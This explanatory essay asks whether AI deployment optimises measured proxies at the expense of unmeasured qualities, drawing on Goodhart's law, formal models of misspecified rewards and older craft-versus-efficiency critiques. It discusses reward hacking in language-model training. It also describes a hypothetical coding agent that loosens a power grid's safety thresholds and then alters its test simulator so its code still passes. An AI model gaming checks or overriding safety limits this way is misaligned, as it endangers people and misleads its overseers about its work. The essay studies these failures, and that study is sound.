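# Does AI deployment optimise what is measured at the expense of what is not?

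## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that AI systems, and the organisations that use them, pursue what is easy to measure and neglect what is not. For example, the managers of a customer support desk might count how many tickets (logged requests for help) it closes per hour, but not call people back to ask whether the fault was fixed. If the desk hands its calls to an AI system and the count doubles, the managers cannot tell from that figure whether the system is handling calls quickly and well or closing tickets whenever a caller falls silent, even though many of those callers have given up.

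Tickets closed per hour is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure, in this case helping callers. Ratings, test scores, clicks and cost per task are proxies too, and nobody could train a model or run a large organisation without some. Optimisation pressure is how hard someone searches for ways to raise a proxy. Critics say that under enough of it, the qualities the proxy leaves out get worse. Displacement is a decline that happens in this way. The idea resembles an older complaint that efficiency drives out craft, but people who argue for it usually cite a remark that an economist made as a joke.

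### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy, described in *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) how a relationship the Bank relied on broke down. In 1970 the Bank published his work on how much money people in Britain wanted to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used that as one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending, since interest rates alone should then keep the money supply in check. Within a couple of years, broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, was growing far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, while a narrower measure behaved as before. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to banks that were newly free to compete for deposits. He also noticed similar breakdowns in other countries, and that the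 relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator.

He turned this into what he called a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes it as saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The sentence is about prediction. A government finds that two quantities move together and changes one in order to change the other, but the relationship breaks down, even if nobody cheats. *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales may well predict births a year or so later, but if a government restricted them to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings.

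The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a harsher conclusion from studying how governments evaluate their own programmes and, as Manheim and Garrabrant note, arguably did so first. Under Campbell's law, the more officials rely on a "quantitative social indicator" for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt" the very activity that officials wanted to track. In one of his examples, which is close to the support desk, an employment office judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, and they conducted quick, ineffective interviews. In another, police forces were under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, so both the crime statistics and his sentence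 were wrong.

The version most people quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose paper *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) dealt with the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about examination performance, according to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law*. Her sentence is the most sweeping of the three, since it drops both the money supply and Goodhart's cautious "tend to". It also doesn't mention harm to the thing measured, though her paper alleges such harm, describing audit as something that "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits".

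Goodhart's and Strathern's sentences describe a measure becoming unreliable. Only the second half of Campbell's law describes the activity itself getting worse, which is what critics of AI deployment need to show. Either can happen without the other. At the support desk, the count of closed tickets may stay accurate while callers get worse help. Or staff may pad the count with duplicate tickets while every caller still gets the help they called for. Evidence that a score no longer tracks its goal is therefore not enough to show that anyone is worse off.

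These laws describe tendencies and, unlike laws of physics, allow exceptions. In a 2023 interview from the University of Bonn, a researcher who had compared such failures across many fields described a general pressure that pushes a measure away from its goal. The researcher added that the measure need not become useless, and that much of the work was about what holds the pressure back. *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, a defence of business metrics in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes the historian Jerry Muller, a leading critic of targets, as objecting to "not metrics, but metric fixation". Deciding whether displacement happened in a given case therefore requires evidence about that case, not just a quotation from Goodhart.

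### Gaming, surrogation and displacement

Discussions of Goodhart's law often run together a trick, a mistake and a loss.

Gaming means raising a proxy in a way that does not serve the goal, as when a support agent closes a ticket and tells the caller to open a new one. People who game a target usually know what they are doing. The term also covers an AI system that learns to game the score it is trained on, even if it has nothing that deserves to be called intent.

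Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, coined the term "surrogation" for managers' tendency to treat a measure as though it were the aim it represents. In two experiments, they found the tendency stronger when a manager's pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. *Surrogation*, a later study, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to cause it, even without pay tied to the measure. Its results also supported the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping measure and goal apart. A support desk manager who abolishes follow-up calls because they "hurt productivity" may sincerely believe that good service consists of tickets per hour.

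Displacement is the loss that callers bear. Gaming and surrogation can each lead to displacement, but neither guarantees it, and it can happen without either. For example, honest staff who work faster to meet a target may stop explaining to callers how to avoid the fault next time. Every ticket they close is still a solved problem, but callers have lost something they valued. An experiment showing that a model games a test therefore identifies one way harm could come about, but doesn't establish that harm occurred.

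### Where the optimising happens

Some of the searching happens inside the model during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from a vast body of writing. This makes it fluent but not especially helpful, so its developers train it further to increase a score. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. The developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, and use it to grade far more answers than people could read. During reinforcement learning, the main model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For some tasks, the score comes from another AI's labels or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

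The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses r\*(x, y) for how good answer y to request x really is, by the developer's own standards, and r̃(x, y) for the score. Nobody can observe r\*, so training raises r̃ instead. The score is misspecified whenever it ranks answers in a different order from r\*. For example, a caller might ask for a refund that the rules do not allow, and one answer explains the refusal while another is warm and vague. If raters tend to prefer the warm one, the reward model will learn to score it higher, and the main model will learn to be warm and vague. According to the survey, a higher score tends to mean a better answer early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual kinds of answer. The scorer was trained on few examples of these, so its scores for them are a poor guide to quality.

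Developers and buyers also compare finished models, usually with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a benchmark is valid only while performance on it correlates with the ability it was built to detect. That link weakens when the test items turn up in the training data, when developers report results selectively, or when they tune a model to its raters' tastes. Campbell described a similar problem in schools in Texarkana, in the United States, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the children the answers to items on the final test. He thought achievement tests might well be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value once the scores became the goal.

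A deployer is any organisation that uses an AI system, whether or not it built the system. Deployers optimise in a simpler way, without a reward model. Their managers choose which tasks to automate based on cost, speed or volume, then extend whatever improves the monthly figures and drop the rest. Even if a model's training had no flaws, a support desk could still send it calls that it handles badly, because each call now costs pennies.

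Either kind of search can go wrong for the same basic reason. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on failure modes, points out that if a proxy M and a goal V are correlated in ordinary conditions, it does not follow that the course of action with the highest expected M also has the highest expected V. Among human agents at the support desk, those who close the most tickets may well be the most helpful, since they know the product best. But a search through every possible way of closing tickets will also find ways that no conscientious agent would have tried. Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures into four variants.

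Evidence about training does not carry over to deployment, or the reverse. A laboratory result in which a model over-optimises its reward model is weak evidence about whether a bank's customers got worse service, as is a botched chatbot launch about reward models. Training and deployment are connected in one case, when a deployer buys whichever model has the highest benchmark score.

### A test in four parts

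A case bears out the critics' claim in full only if four things are true of it:

1. A proxy steered decisions, in training the model or in deploying it.
2. The proxy rose.
3. Some valued quality outside the proxy fell, against a fair comparison.
4. The optimisation of the proxy caused the fall.

The first condition is met only if a person or a training procedure acted on the number, though the surrogation experiments suggest that managers may do so even when no bonus depends on it. If the proxy never rose, whatever went wrong was not a case of improving what is measured at the expense of what is not.

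Most anecdotes fail to make a fair comparison. The service should be compared with what callers would otherwise have got, either from the human desk with its own queues and errors or from the same model before the extra training, rather than with a perfect service. Ambulance services in the United Kingdom once provided an unusually good comparison. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) explains that all the UK countries shared a target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, but only England built the target into a public ranking of its services. Comparing England with its neighbours therefore reveals more about the effect of ranking than any before-and-after figure for England alone. Goodhart had a similar but rougher comparison, since the narrower measure of money kept behaving as it had before while the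 Bank's preferred measure did not.

Cause is harder still, because at least three other stories can produce a disappointing AI system.

A poor result may mean that the system was not good enough. A weak chatbot should do badly on both measured and unmeasured qualities, and a better model should improve both. Under displacement, the measured quality rises as the unmeasured one falls, and the gap widens as optimisation gets stronger. The two explanations are hard to tell apart when a system is weak at exactly the things its training never scored. Only a comparison with a similar model that was optimised less strongly, or scored on more qualities, could separate them in that case.

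Alternatively, the deployer may have foreseen that service would get somewhat worse and decided that the saving was worth it, much as a budget airline does with legroom. Callers may be worse off and have every right to complain, but the firm weighed their loss against the saving rather than overlooking it. Internal documents, where they exist, can settle whether the firm foresaw the loss. A deployer's response to bad news is weaker evidence, since a firm that reverses course may have discovered a loss it had missed or may only have disliked the publicity.

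Average quality can also fall because AI increases volume. Suppose the human desk took 100 calls a day and helped 80 of the callers. An AI system is cheap enough to take another 100 calls from people who previously had nobody to call, and it helps 50 of them. The share of callers helped has dropped from 80% to 65%, though no caller is worse off. When AI makes text, images and code cheaper to produce, their average quality can fall in the same way, without any single item being worse than it would have been. A large volume of adequate material may still do harm, by making good work harder to find or exhausting the people who must sort through it, but that is a separate claim and needs separate evidence.

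The critics' claim is about qualities that the deployer does not measure, so the deployer's records cannot establish that those qualities fell. Someone has to check them separately. English health policy had this problem in the 2000s. In *What's measured is what matters*, the political scientists Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood argued that governing by targets assumes that a part can stand for the whole and that gaming does not matter. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, their article in the medical journal BMJ, adds that there were no usable data on the clinical quality of much of health care. When a hospital reported that it had met its targets, neither the government nor the public could tell which of four outcomes lay behind the report, and in only one of them was all well in both the measured and the unmeasured parts.

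Someone outside the loop therefore has to measure the unmeasured quality at least once, and preferably both before and after the change. For the support desk, a researcher could ring 200 callers a week later and ask whether the fault came back. Her figure is also a proxy, but nobody has had a reason to distort it because nobody has been using it as a target. That would change if the desk started paying bonuses on call-back scores. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator found out what the contractors were doing. Where no outsider has checked, neither the critic nor the deployer can show whether the quality declined.

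## Formal models of optimising an incomplete measure

An outside check can show whether an unmeasured quality fell in one case. Economists and computer scientists have also built mathematical models to work out when to expect such a fall. The models' results depend on assumptions that are easy to miss.

### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a machine a job but can describe only part of what she wants. The state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute she cares about, and her utility U rises with every attribute. The machine maximises a proxy that counts only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each one it counts. Resources are finite, so the state must satisfy a constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing any of them uses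 up resources. Each attribute has a minimum value.

They prove (Theorem 1) that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed room to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. That would increase the score, so the state would not be final. The machine lowers the omitted attributes because they take up room, even though the proxy doesn't penalise them.

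The paper's example is a content recommendation system with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their unweighted sum. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers' proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. The system begins with a chronological or random feed, in which diversity and well-being are high.

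For example, suppose the feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), no attribute can fall below zero, and the system raises the two counted attributes by equal amounts.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Peak | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End, limit of 100 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
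| End, limit of 225 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 0 | 0 | 21.2 | 21.2 |

At first, optimising the proxy raises the total from 16 to 20, because revenue and good engagement are scarce and giving up a little diversity yields a lot of both. The trade-off then gets steadily worse, but the total stays above 16 until the proxy is about 99% of the way to its maximum. In the last stretch, the system gives up its remaining unit of diversity and its remaining unit of well-being for 0.07 of revenue and 0.07 of engagement quality.

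In the last row of the table, the limit rises from 100 to 225. The omitted pair, diversity and well-being, still ends at zero, but the total is now 21.2, which is higher than at the start and higher than anyone could have reached under the old limit. (A limit of 128 would be enough to bring the final total back to 16.) A technology that lets an organisation do more with the same staff and hours raises the limit in roughly this way. AI could therefore displace everything its deployers fail to measure, down to zero, and still leave people better off overall.

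That is a weaker defence of the technology than it may seem. Under the higher limit, the best possible total is 30, with every attribute at 7.5, so the gap between the actual total and the best possible one has grown from 5.9 to 8.8. The total also doesn't show that the platform gains the revenue while its users lose well-being.

In this example the floor at zero keeps the loss small. Theorem 2 of the same paper gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every utility level u, the set of states that are within the resource limit and have utility of at least u must be compact. Here this means roughly that a state cannot keep changing in one direction without either exceeding the resource limit or falling below u. If this condition holds, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually bring utility down to u or lower, however low u is, provided that the floor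 of an omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds. Given some technical assumptions, the condition is met, for example, when each additional unit of an attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it takes.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates this with a simpler world. There are two goods, say happiness x and beauty y, with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and value is x + y. If beauty cannot fall below zero, a machine that maximises happiness alone ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0. If the floor for beauty were −10 instead, the machine would lower beauty to −10 to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and total value would fall from 4.25 to about −5.7.

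Neth argues that Theorem 2 is both too weak and too strong as an account of what goes wrong with proxies. It is too weak because so much depends on the floor. With beauty floored at zero, someone who starts at (3, 3) drops from 6 to 4.25, but someone who starts at (2, 2) rises from 4 to 4.25. It is too strong because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail in those cases too. Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and that every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than today's. When this condition holds, fully optimising the proxy does more harm than doing nothing. Of the two starting points above, only (3, 3) meets it.

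This test seems more useful for judging a real deployment, because one can ask people who know the service whether they would rather keep it as it is than accept any achievable amount of what is measured with this one quality gone. A support desk that was already very bad might fail the test, because its users would have little to lose.

### Paying for one of two tasks

Economists had already studied this problem in employees. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker who has two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. They showed that paying for the measured task can backfire when the tasks compete for the worker's attention, because the worker gives up bonus pay for every hour spent on the other task.

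Suppose a support agent works eight hours a day and can spend each hour either closing tickets or teaching callers how to avoid the fault next time. On a flat wage she doesn't mind which she does, so she splits the day evenly, as her manager asks. With a bonus for each ticket, she would work ten hours, all on tickets. If the value to callers is the sum of the hours spent on each task, the bonus raises it from 8 to 10. But if each task is useless without the other, so that value is the product of the hours, the bonus cuts it from 16 (4 × 4) to 0 (10 × 0).

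In the second case, it is best to pay no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom's result requires that the employer cannot measure the second task but needs some of it done, that the worker cares about her total hours but not how they are split between the tasks, and that she will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The result holds even if she is indifferent to risk, which matters because economists had usually explained weak incentives as a way of sparing workers from risky pay. Weak bonuses make sense when the employer can measure the second task only roughly. As that measurement improves, the employer can safely pay more for both tasks. If doing one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the measurable one encourages both.

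They also considered splitting the job, with one worker doing the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another doing the rest on a flat wage. Firms do something similar when they give an AI system the countable part of a job and leave the rest to staff. This works if the tasks can be done separately, but not if, for example, the best time to teach a caller is while fixing the fault she called about.

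The worker's willingness to do decent work without a bonus is the condition that transfers least well to AI. A flat wage relies on habits and professional standards that the employer never had to write down. The machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has "no inherent connection to the human's utility function", so it lacks such habits and standards. A language model is arguably somewhere between the two, since it was trained on a great deal of text about how considerate people behave, and light further training may preserve much of what it learned.

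### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Trade-offs between attributes are one of several reasons a proxy can diverge from its goal. Manheim and Garrabrant classify these failures by cause.

Regressional failure occurs when a score is part merit and part noise, because picking the highest score also selects for good luck. A firm that buys the top-scoring model out of fifty should expect it to do somewhat less well on the firm's own work. Only an exact measure avoids this entirely.

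Extremal failure occurs when someone pushes the proxy beyond the range in which it was checked. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. If they do, the relationship between measured wind speed and damage that looked reliable in ordinary weather will be wrong in a hurricane.

Causal failure happens when someone changes the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. Test marks usually rise when pupils learn more, but a teacher who raises the marks by altering them does not help pupils learn.

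Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

Only the last of these requires someone to exploit the measure deliberately, which is one reason good intentions are a poor safeguard. The failures also differ in how much harm they do. Under ordinary regressional failure, the firm that buys the top-scoring model is disappointed but still gets a better model than it would have by choosing at random. Whether that remains true as selection gets harsher depends on what kind of luck affects the scores.

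### When the errors have heavy tails

The proxy can be written as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ (xi) is the error. The tail of a distribution describes how common its extreme values are. Adult height has a thin tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average. Wealth has a heavy tail, since a few people are many thousands of times richer than the average. A reward model with thin-tailed errors might be a point or two out on most answers, and never much more. One with heavy-tailed errors might score nearly every answer correctly but occasionally give a nonsensical answer an enormous score.

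In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the difference between the measure and the goal determines which form applies.

Their proof, like other early work on the question, assumed that the error was unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption. They represent optimisation as throwing away every case that scores below a threshold m, then raising m. If G and ξ both follow a normal distribution (the thin-tailed bell curve), with variances a and b and covariance c, and G varies more than the error does, then for high thresholds the average value of the goal among the survivors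 is roughly

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is four fifths, so raising the threshold by 10 points improves the goal by about 8 points, even though the correlation between score and goal among cases above the threshold shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case. A finding that benchmark scores no longer track quality among the very best models therefore doesn't show that raising scores further is pointless.

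When errors are heavy-tailed and the goal is thin-tailed, the highest scores come almost entirely from large errors. If these errors are equally likely on good and bad answers, the top-scoring answers will be about as good as answers picked at random. If they tend to occur on bad answers, selection does harm. In the example that Majka and El-Mhamdi work out, the average value of the goal falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b now describes the shape of the error's tail. With b = 3, doubling the threshold m cuts that average to a quarter. Error and goal are connected in this example, and a thinner tail (a larger b) makes the fall faster, whereas a thicker tail makes things worse when they are unrelated.

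Developers commonly penalise a model during training for straying too far from its original behaviour, but this does not necessarily keep it away from the flukes. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, earlier work by Kwa and colleagues showed that when rewards are heavy-tailed, there is always a way of behaving that earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a low penalty while the true reward stays low.

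These theorems don't establish which kind of error a real system has. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimise general-purpose AI, because the error's tail depends on a goal that nobody can write down. Nobody can therefore calculate in advance where optimisation turns harmful. The paper also considers the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default, because human preferences have many dimensions along which an error could grow.

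The point about calculation is convincing. The claim about the default is closer to an educated guess, because the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in practice. People can also notice a turning point they could not have predicted. Experimenters have done this by comparing reward models' scores with a separate standard as training went on.

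### Objectives that are only slightly wrong

If a proxy is within some small amount ε of the true value in every state, the state that maximises the proxy is at most 2ε worse than the best available. This is because the proxy can be at most ε too high for the chosen state and at most ε too low for the best one. A large loss is therefore possible only if the proxy has a large error in at least one state.

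One such state can be enough, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) illustrate with a railway junction in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Two trains are approaching two switches, with four possible outcomes. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight on, at 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns off, depending on which, and at 0 if both turn and crash. A proxy that agrees on the first three outcomes but scores the crash at 1.0 is right about three quarters of them, yet a machine that maximises it will crash the trains. A bigger junction would have exponentially more outcomes, but a mistake about just one could still be fatal as long as people consider none of them perfect. For worlds that vary continuously, Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists however small and rare its disagreements with human values have to be. The proxy they construct gives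 high scores to the worst state and a very small region around it.

These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but they don't estimate how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and concede that the spiked function isn't natural. They do establish that no test that samples ordinary states and tolerates a few disagreements can rule out disaster. Developers test in much the same way when they check a reward model against a sample of human ratings.

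They also examine a natural remedy, measuring everything. A proxy can include every attribute people care about but weight them differently from the way people do. Any state in which no attribute could rise without another falling is the result of optimising some proxy of this kind, however little people like that state. Their example is an AI agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. It has accurate figures for meals served and customer satisfaction, and its objective rewards both, but it may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

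How much this matters depends on how wrong the weights are. In the content example with the limit at 100, if a proxy counts all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement quality twice the weight of the others, the total ends at 19.0, close to the maximum of 20. At ten times the weight, the total ends at 15.5, a little below where it started. Adding the missing metric helps a good deal even if the weights are inaccurate, but a very small weight may not be enough.

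A proxy can also go wrong by counting something it should leave out. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a world with three states: a waiting state worth 0 points, an intermediate state worth −1, and a goal with a large reward, after which the agent has to go back and wait. Suppose the goal is worth 20 points and the wait lasts about 100 steps. Repeating this cycle earns a little under 0.2 points per step on average. Now suppose the proxy gives 1 point for being in the intermediate state, since that state leads to the goal. The agent stays there forever, because that earns 1 proxy point per step, much more than repeating the cycle. Its true score is −1 per step, the worst possible.

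This resembles surrogation, but here the mistake arises in a training procedure. A common way of learning rewards from people's choices assumes that they choose what they enjoy, although they often choose what they expect to be good for them later. An assistant that watches someone pick vegetables over ice cream for her health may conclude that she loves vegetables. The theorem covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general version to future work. They expect similar problems wherever the real reward comes rarely and an agent can linger in a state that leads to it.

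### What decides whether displacement follows

Theorem 1 depends first on scarcity, meaning that the omitted attributes use resources that could otherwise raise the proxy. If the content feed had started at (1, 1, 5, 5), it would have used only 52 of its 100 units, and the system could have raised revenue and engagement quality to 5 each without changing the other two attributes. AI often creates such slack by making work cheaper, but a deployer can always use it up by increasing whatever the deployer measures.

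Some omitted qualities don't compete with the measured ones for resources, and some even support them. If users abandon a feed that keeps showing them the same thing, a system optimised for revenue tends to keep some variety. Cutting that variety would then free no resources for increasing revenue, and the proof of Theorem 1 would not apply. But this protects variety only partly, because optimising for revenue gives no reason to provide more of it than revenue requires.

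People may also value attributes as substitutes, so that plenty of one makes up for a lack of another, or as complements, so that each is worth little without the others. Treating value as a sum makes them substitutes, and the favourable result with the limit of 225 depends on that. If value were the product of the four attributes, the feed would start at 49, peak at 625 and end at 0, whatever the limit, because a larger budget cannot compensate for the loss of an essential attribute. Much of the disagreement about whether AI makes a service better or worse may be about whether attributes are substitutes or complements. People who agree about every fact may still disagree about whether speed makes up for a lack of warmth.

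These results assume a fixed proxy, but in practice people revise their targets. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied a person who can replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the machine may waste omitted attributes for no benefit, her safest course is to switch it off at once. If it gives them up only in exchange for something the proxy counts, she can do better by having the proxy count the attributes with the highest sensitivity. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase would use. Utility is then guaranteed to rise if the machine takes small steps.

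In the content example, with the original limit and start, the sensitivities are 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy was initially the right one. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and the system should stop. If it had overshot to (7, 7, 1, 1), the right proxy would have been diversity and well-being. If the machine can also hold every unmentioned attribute constant, a proxy that always counts the most and least sensitive attributes leads to the best possible state. However, the person has to see the whole state at every step, including the well-being that was too hard to measure originally. She may need only a rough idea of which attribute is scarcest at each step. The machine must also move slowly enough for her to react.

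The theorems on unbounded loss and heavy tails rest on one remaining assumption, that optimisation pressure grows without limit. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give results for both strong and limited pressure. For a highly capable agent whose fixed objective scores only outcomes, they prove a lower bound on how much information about human preferences the objective must contain to be safe. The bound is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome is unattainable. They argue that this bound is prohibitively large in realistic settings.

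In one thought experiment, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid, and its score depends on having few outages and passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Only a competent agent could do this. The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, or nothing beyond a fixed group of similar ones. Real reward models generalise more flexibly, so the bound may overstate the difficulty.

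A companion result, called Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. If some of the agent's default behaviours are better than others, there is a proxy and a moderate level of optimisation pressure that together improve on the status quo, however little information the designer supplies. The right level varies from case to case, and the theorem doesn't show how to find it. Because too much pressure can do harm, a more capable system can produce a worse result from the same instructions. A weak optimiser might never have pushed the content feed past its peak of 20, whereas a strong one would have continued until it fell to 14.1.

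## The argument from craft against efficiency

These models start from a given list of attributes and leave open which ones a deployer is likely to omit. An older tradition of critics has an answer, which is that organisations neglect craft. By craft they mean the care and judgement that people put into their work, and what doing it well gives them in return. No single writer set out the whole argument, but its premises, gathered from several, are roughly these:

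1. Some work has value that depends on how people do it, beyond the output that a manager can count.
2. Organisations choose their methods by efficiency, which means countable output for a given cost.
3. Care and judgement take time without adding to the count, so organisations gradually cut them.
4. AI makes countable output far cheaper, which makes the cuts more tempting.
5. People who work to a count for long enough come to want what it records, so few of them object.

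If all of this is true, AI deployment will drive out craft, and many of the people who could notice will no longer mind.

### From Venetian glass to step counts

In *The Stones of Venice* (1853), the art critic John Ruskin granted that modern English glass was clear, regular and accurately cut, whereas old Venetian glass was muddy and clumsy. But the English worker thought only about matching his pattern, while the Venetian invented a new design for every glass. "You cannot have the finish and the varied form too", Ruskin wrote, because a man who is thinking about his edges cannot be thinking about his design. Invention can't be checked against a pattern the way an edge can, so this is close to the two-task problem that Holmström and Milgrom formalised in 1991. Ruskin also described workers who chopped glass rods into beads by hand all day, so his complaint was about dividing work into mindless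 pieces, with or without a machine.

William Morris, a designer and socialist who admired Ruskin, put more of the blame on profit. In his lecture *Useful Work versus Useless Toil* (1884), he said that worthwhile work offers the hope of rest, of a product worth having and of pleasure in the work itself. Machines could have relieved people of drudgery, but in his view their owners used them to replace skilled workers with unskilled ones, whom they drove harder. A few years later he called machine production "altogether an evil" as a condition of life, but he thought machines were still needed for the time being as a means to better conditions.

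Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, extended the complaint from factories to society as a whole. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he defined technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. That covers office procedures and propaganda as well as machines, which is why Greenhalgh, in *what I dislike about AI isn't the tech*, considers it more accurate to call Ellul a critic of technique than of technology. Ellul argued that once measurement shows one method to be clearly the most efficient, adopting it is no longer really a choice. Those who refuse it lose to those who adopt it. That is a reason to expect organisations to keep cutting, but it is weaker where they face less competition, so a public library can turn down the efficient method at less risk than an airline can.

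The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre described what counting leaves out. In *After Virtue* (1981), he imagined giving a child sweets to play chess, with extra sweets for winning. A child who wants only the sweets has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. Once she cares about the analytical skill and strategic imagination that chess develops, she has no reason to cheat, because she would defeat only herself. Sweets, money and status are external goods. People can get them in other ways, and one person's gain usually leaves less for everyone else. Internal goods exist only within the practice, and achieving them benefits the whole community of players. Practices need institutions such as chess clubs, universities and hospitals, which have to pursue money and status to survive and may corrupt the practices that depend on them. MacIntyre defined a practice narrowly, however, counting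 architecture but not bricklaying, and closing support tickets would probably not qualify either.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains why people might stop objecting. *Value Capture* (2024) describes people with rich and subtle values who enter a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical, version of those values, which then takes over their reasoning. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about steps. This resembles the surrogation that Choi and colleagues found among managers, but Nguyen is more concerned with the effect on a person's own life. Working out what health or good scholarship means for oneself is part of running one's own life, and people who adopt a standard number leave that job to whoever designed it. They may be content afterwards, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to detect the loss.

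### AI-written code and the hotel doorman

In a January 2026 essay, Alex Wennerberg applied Ellul's ideas to AI-written code and drew a comparison with Bandcamp and Spotify. Bandcamp is an online shop where listeners buy music from artists and labels. Spotify sells subscriptions to a vast catalogue and pays rights holders largely by their share of streams. Both can deliver the same recording online, so they differ largely in what each business rewards, and this kind of difference mattered to Ellul. A similar difference exists in software. A company that rewards features shipped per week has good reason to accept any code from a model that runs. A programmer who also wants the next person to understand the code may use the same model and rewrite half of what it produces.

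In February Wennerberg wrote that he no longer agreed with much of the essay, and he returned to the subject in March. His change of mind doesn't refute the argument, but it does mean that the January version isn't his settled view.

Business readers are more likely to know the argument as the "doorman fallacy", a term from *Alchemy* (2019) by the advertising executive Rory Sutherland. A hotel defines its doorman's job as opening the door, replaces him with an automatic door and counts his wage as a saving. But the doorman also hailed taxis, recognised regular guests, monitored security and signalled that the hotel was expensive. Without him, the hotel may no longer be able to charge as much for a room.

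In Sutherland's story, the hotel's owner loses money by replacing the doorman, so the hotel has made a mistake by its own standards and should want to correct it, as some companies that automated customer service later did. Ruskin, by contrast, would have objected to the glassworks however well it was doing. The story doesn't show that automatic doors are usually a mistake. If guests now order taxis by phone and would prefer a cheaper room, the doorman may not be worth his wage. The fallacy is to compare that wage with the value of opening doors alone. A hotel that also counts his other work could still decide to let him go.

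### Indifference, cheapness and the maker's loss

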